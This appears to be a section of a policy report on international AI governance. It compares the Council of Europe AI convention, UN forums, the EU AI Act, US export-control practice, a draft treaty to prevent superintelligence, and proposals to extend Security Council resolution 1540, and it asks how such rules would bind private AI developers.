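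The comparison is also limited because a supplier of chemicals or microbes can honour that promise while checking who receives each shipment, whereas anyone can download a public model, including criminals. Governments could get closer to the treaties' bargain by leaving most models open and restricting only those that tests show to have dangerous abilities. Researchers and public services abroad could then get cheap access to the restricted models or supervised private copies. Lewis doubts that anyone yet understands AI well enough to set thresholds that would last. Recipient countries would also want a guarantee that the supplier could not cut them off in a political dispute, which they already have with a model they have downloaded.

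## AI agreements and treaty proposals: what they require of private actors

No treaty in force in December 2026 requires governments to control who trains or releases a powerful AI model. European governments have negotiated a general AI treaty that has not yet taken effect, and the United Nations has set up forums for discussion. The strictest duties on AI companies come from European Union law. Researchers have drafted a far more demanding agreement, under which governments would license large training runs, move most AI chips into inspected buildings and ban some research.

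### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first binding international treaty meant to keep AI use consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Eleven non-members, including the United States and Japan, joined the negotiations, but China did not.

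A government that joins the Council of Europe's AI convention must apply all of it to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, but its duties regarding other companies are looser. Article 3 (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each government to "address risks and impacts" from private actors and to declare how it will do so. The government can apply the convention's principles to them directly or take "other appropriate measures". An explanatory report from the Council of Europe (2024) says that this duty is binding but that administrative and even voluntary measures can satisfy it. A government could therefore comply by agreeing a code of practice with its AI companies, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) requires criminal penalties.

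The convention comes from the Council of Europe, whose main work is holding governments to human rights standards. Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that this background affected how the treaty covers public authorities and private actors.

The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to work that protects their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. A company could therefore train a frontier model, and a thief could steal it, before most of the convention applied. Members must set up independent domestic oversight and report on their measures within two years of joining, but the convention has no inspectors or penalties.

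The Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in late October 2026 but only one ratification, by the EU in May. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member. If enough governments ratified in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until April 2027. Three signatories had declared their plans for private actors. Norway will apply the convention's principles to them, Ukraine promised other measures without describing them, and the EU will rely on its AI Act.

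### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research for governments without prescribing policy, and the dialogue brings governments together with companies and researchers. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can impose duties on governments or companies.

The Security Council could impose duties on every state, as it did in resolution 1540, but it has not tried to do so for AI. It held a high-level debate on AI in September 2025. On 31 December four of its fifteen members, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, issued a non-binding joint statement promising to follow AI's effects on international security. France was the only permanent member to support it. According to a Stimson Center commentary, the statement takes no position on how to govern AI because UN members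 disagree about whether the Council should have any role.

### European law and American practice

The EU's AI Act applies to companies directly, without each member state having to pass a statute as the CWC requires. Any company, wherever it is based, that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright.

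The EU AI Act presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses a "systemic risk", which can include making weapons easier to develop. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These duties can influence any company that wants European customers. They do little to constrain a laboratory that uses its model only internally, and they don't cover someone who downloads a model to commit a crime, which is a matter for the police.

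The United States supervises its developers without a treaty. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In October, an analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, called the result a de facto licensing system. A government with suitable laws can evidently act against a developer quickly, but other countries have no treaty right to see tests of the models or to require testing.

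### A draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues wrote their 2025 draft agreement to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence. They present it as an example, call its numbers guesses and accept that governments are not yet willing to sign it. Its proposed limits on chips and training runs are the most detailed available.

Article I would require each member to prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence in its jurisdiction, and not to permit work that materially advances towards it. This duty resembles the central one in the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

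No prosecutor could prove that a half-finished model would one day become superintelligent, so the draft treaty treats any unauthorised development that exceeds its training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. This is nearly the opposite of the general purpose criterion, which depends on intent. A rule based on size is much easier to enforce, but it would also make some harmless projects illegal, so a technical body could approve exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles.

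#### Permission to train

Article IV would require a government to apply the training limits to every company and person in its jurisdiction. Before any run large enough to need approval, the government would have to give the technical body access to all the code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing at the site, and either country could refuse. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

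The draft agreement's governing council would begin with only the United States and China as members, so a French company would need permission from both governments to train a medium-sized model. Chemical companies, by contrast, declare their plans to the OPCW without waiting for a foreign inspector's approval. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement could work without the United States and China, but it may be hard to persuade other governments to accept this arrangement.

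#### Owners and makers of chips

Article V, which covers chip registers and declared facilities, would let large data centres stay where they are and remain privately owned. The owner of a small cluster, such as a university or a new company, might have to send its chips to a larger centre and use them remotely. Owners would need supervision to destroy a broken chip and permission to resell its parts. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use its constitutional power to take private property for public purposes, but it would have to pay compensation.

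Article VII adds continuous checks on what the chips are doing. If inspectors could not determine this, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Constant supervision of private business has precedents. The American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, and meat companies cannot slaughter animals without government inspectors present. But those inspectors work for the company's own government. Military and intelligence data centres could have lighter checks, with less access for foreigners, though other members might consider that unfair.

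Under Article VI, a factory would have to stop making AI chips if the technical body could not track them. Members could normally sell chips to one another but would normally refuse sales to countries outside the agreement, which would give governments a reason to join.

TSMC, which is based in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI chips. Taiwan could not easily sign such a treaty, because China claims the island and most countries do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues propose copying an arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear plants, under which Taiwan accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A treaty can therefore cover a crucial company without its government joining, provided that government cooperates.

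#### Researchers

Articles VIII and IX restrict research, because better training methods would eventually make the limits on computing power useless. Members would ban or monitor research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on more efficient AI chips and on spreading training across small sites. Members also could not fund, teach or publish the banned research. Work on a particular application, such as diagnosing disease, would remain allowed if it did not advance general abilities.

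The draft would require each government to have an agency that explains these limits to researchers and punishes violations severely enough to deter them, and to pass any laws the agency needs. These requirements are more specific than the BWC's, but unlike the CWC, the draft does not expressly require governments to impose criminal penalties or apply their laws to citizens abroad. A researcher could move to a country outside the agreement and continue the restricted work there.

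How well such a ban would work depends on how many people can do the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Governments could plausibly interview a group of that size, place auditors in the riskiest organisations and notice who changes jobs. They could also pay these staff to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did with former Soviet weapons scientists. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and several million have at least basic technical knowledge. The draft concedes that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different approach to AI without being noticed.

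The harm to civil liberties would be considerable. The closest precedent is a 1946 American law that treats information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, including a private person, produces it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the law is compatible with free speech, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb. AI research is a much larger field than weapons design, and its results have many more peaceful uses.

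#### Detecting and stopping violations

Article X relies heavily on insiders. Members would protect anyone who reported a hidden data centre or banned research, cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented the report, and offer the person asylum. This could be one of the draft's most useful ideas for controlling private actors, because people working on a project inside a company or a violent group know about it even when satellites can't detect it.

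Members could also request a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours, but both the United States and China would have to approve it. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own companies, which no single government can do under the CWC.

If diplomacy and sanctions failed, Article XII would let members sabotage a project, seize its chips or, as a last resort, attack it. The target could be a state or any "other actor", inside or outside the agreement. Members would agree not to treat such an attack as aggression if it was necessary and proportionate. That promise would not bind countries outside the agreement, and a treaty cannot remove their rights without their consent. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but lawyers disagree about how far that right covers a threat that has not yet materialised, let alone one from a private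 laboratory.

### Extending resolution 1540 to AI

A Security Council resolution would avoid years of ratification. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, proposes widening resolution 1540 to cover AI's effects on weapons of mass destruction, with guidelines for applying the new rules. The resolution arguably already covers an autonomous system designed to deliver such a weapon, as an unmanned "means of delivery". Punzi is concerned about AI that makes existing weapons easier to produce, and about generative AI that might itself count as a weapon of mass destruction because of its power to deceive and manipulate people. Punzi also sees an important gap in the resolution, which seems to exclude dual-use technology.

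That gap is smaller than Punzi suggests. The resolution's special design requirement applies only to means of delivery, and its rules on related materials already cover dual-use items on national control lists, such as fermenters. A government could add specialised AI tools for toxin design to its list. The resolution also requires states to outlaw making biological weapons, with or without a chatbot's help.

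It does not cover a developer with no interest in weapons who publishes a dangerous model or fails to protect one from theft. It also does not cover a cyberattack that involves no nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.

#### What would the resolution prohibit?

A ban on using AI to make these weapons would add little to the existing text. Treating manipulative content as a weapon of mass destruction would be much worse, because governments that imprison their critics could then claim an international duty to do so. The Council could instead ban unlicensed training above a compute limit. Officials could measure compute, but they would have to keep lowering the limit, and the ban would not apply to anyone running a downloaded model.

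The most useful prohibition would probably cover developers who release, or fail to secure, a model with specified dangerous abilities. It would fill the first gap and require developers to act while they still controlled the model. But it would be hard to write, because someone would have to specify the abilities, design tests for them and decide what counts as adequate security.

#### Who would define it?

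In 2004 the Security Council left such details to national governments, and the resulting rules differ from country to country. Such differences would do more damage in AI, because one government with loose rules could allow the release of a model that anyone in the world can download.

A common technical body would avoid this problem but revive the argument about legitimacy that India and Pakistan made in 2004. Many governments would object to rules written by the countries whose companies lead in AI. In the Council's September 2025 debate, developing countries repeatedly said they feared being left behind. They might find the UN's scientific panel more acceptable, but its mandate is to summarise evidence, not set legal limits.

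#### Would the permanent members agree?

The five permanent members agreed on resolution 1540 comparatively easily in 2004 because it targeted terrorists and traffickers whom none of them wanted to protect. A resolution that limited the training or release of AI models would restrict American and Chinese companies that their governments regard as national assets. Either government could veto it, and so could Russia, which already resists giving the experts on resolution 1540 more freedom.

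A narrower resolution has a better chance of being adopted. It could require every state to criminalize the theft of model weights and to make developers guard their most capable models, much as resolution 1540 requires states to guard dangerous materials. Companies already want to prevent theft, and no permanent member gains if a terrorist group obtains a stolen model. The United States and China might still disagree about what counts as theft, given American accusations that a Chinese company copied an American model's abilities. The resolution also would not stop developers from choosing to release their model weights openly.

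### What comparisons with arms control conclude

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) compares international agreements on nuclear security, chemical weapons, biosecurity and export controls. It examines each agreement's purpose, powers and governance, and what happened when members broke the rules. It draws lessons for AI about strong verification, the balance of power between countries, incentives to join, and ways to adapt to new technology and enforce the rules.

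Two months later, *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024), published in Lawfare, applied this work to a popular proposal for an international AI inspectorate. It concluded that inspectors can provide trusted evidence but cannot make a powerful state act on it. IAEA inspectors found that Iran had broken its nuclear obligations, and Security Council sanctions helped bring about a deal in 2015, but the United States left it in 2018. OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights, but Russia blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. In 2024, the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, and no official OPCW investigation followed.

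Later events in Iran fit this account. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and Scher and colleagues cite the strikes as a precedent for their enforcement article. Inspectors had supplied much of the evidence about Iran's nuclear programme, but individual governments decided how to respond.

Some sceptics doubt that an AI inspectorate is possible yet. Scholars whom Wasil cites point out that governments created the IAEA after two atomic bombings had made the danger obvious, whereas experts still disagree about when and how AI might cause a catastrophe. Wasil accepts this and argues for building a consensus now, so that governments are ready if they become more worried. A scientific panel could help, even without legal powers.

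A more serious objection is that agreements fail when powerful countries lose interest. Wasil replies that nobody should expect constant compliance, and that an AI agreement might only need to last 10, 30 or 50 years, while scientists learn to build advanced systems safely.

This is a reasonable answer for slow projects. A country that breaks a nuclear agreement usually needs years to build a weapon, which gives others time to respond. But a developer can publish a model within hours and cannot take it back. Scher and colleagues are much less tolerant of lapses than Wasil, because they think a single superintelligence built anywhere could be fatal. If they are right, an agreement that works most of the time would be inadequate. An imperfect agreement could still prevent a good deal of harm if the danger is instead a gradual increase in crime and terrorism.

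James Lewis reasonably doubts that anyone can yet set lasting thresholds for AI. The draft agreement partly addresses this concern by allowing its technical body to change a limit immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would have to agree to keep the change. This provides a way to update outdated limits, but doesn't address the possibility that computing power is the wrong thing to measure.

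These comparisons are not fully independent, because Wasil led the case studies and wrote the article, and Peter Barnett worked on both the case studies and the superintelligence draft. The article's examples of rule-breaking all involve governments. They are good evidence on whether inspectors can restrain Iran or Syria, but they offer little evidence on whether an agreement can restrain a company or a terrorist group.

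### When companies hold the capability

For most of the twentieth century, governments owned the chemical and biological arsenals that the treaties were meant to abolish. Private industry mattered mainly because states could divert its chemicals or equipment to weapons. Most chemical companies gave up very little under the treaties because they did not sell nerve agents.

Private companies build the most capable AI systems, and a strict agreement would restrict their main product. Scher and colleagues expect that superintelligence, if developed under present conditions, would probably come from a private company with little public oversight. Between one and ten people might then control it.

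AI companies are in some respects easier to control than states. There are few leading developers, their locations are known, and they depend on chips, electricity and investors that governments can influence. Unlike Syria, a company has no seat in an international organisation and no sovereign right to refuse inspectors. Its own government can search its offices, fine it, withdraw a licence or prosecute its managers. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic, for example, took effect without an international vote.

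Some companies may want a common rule. Several AI executives have described advanced AI as a danger to civilisation while continuing to develop it, and Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part because others would build it anyway. Such a company would fall behind its competitors if it stopped alone, but not if they all had to stop too. Careful DNA suppliers have asked for compulsory screening for a similar reason. However, a company that publicly supports regulation in general may not accept a particular limit on its own work.

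Control is harder in other respects, because the government must be willing to impose it. A government may depend on its AI companies for economic growth, military advantage and the expertise to judge what their models can do. Those companies can use that dependence to argue against restrictions, especially by pointing to foreign rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. They think that even if the United States and China both paused, a developer elsewhere might catch up within a couple of years. Chemical companies could rarely argue that a ban on sarin would end their country's technological lead.

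Companies also develop AI much faster than governments conclude treaties. The Council of Europe's convention still lacks four ratifications more than two years after it opened for signature. Over a similar period, the best open models overtook closed models that had recently been the most capable in the world. The draft agreement would require a government to answer a complaint within five days, but only after governments had negotiated and ratified the agreement.

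The Council of Europe's convention and the EU's AI Act both exempt defence and national security work. The rules written for private actors might therefore no longer cover a country's leading AI developer if the government took it over or brought it into a secret military programme. Inspectors would then be checking on a state again, with all the problems they met in Syria.

On balance, a willing government should find a frontier developer much easier to control than a secret weapons programme, and the lack of willing governments is the larger obstacle. Malicious groups are a separate problem because they will not apply for a training licence. Nearly all of them would have to get a capable model from someone else, however, so a licensing system could still affect them indirectly by requiring developers to protect their model weights and check suspicious customers. It would not affect access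 to models that anyone can already download.
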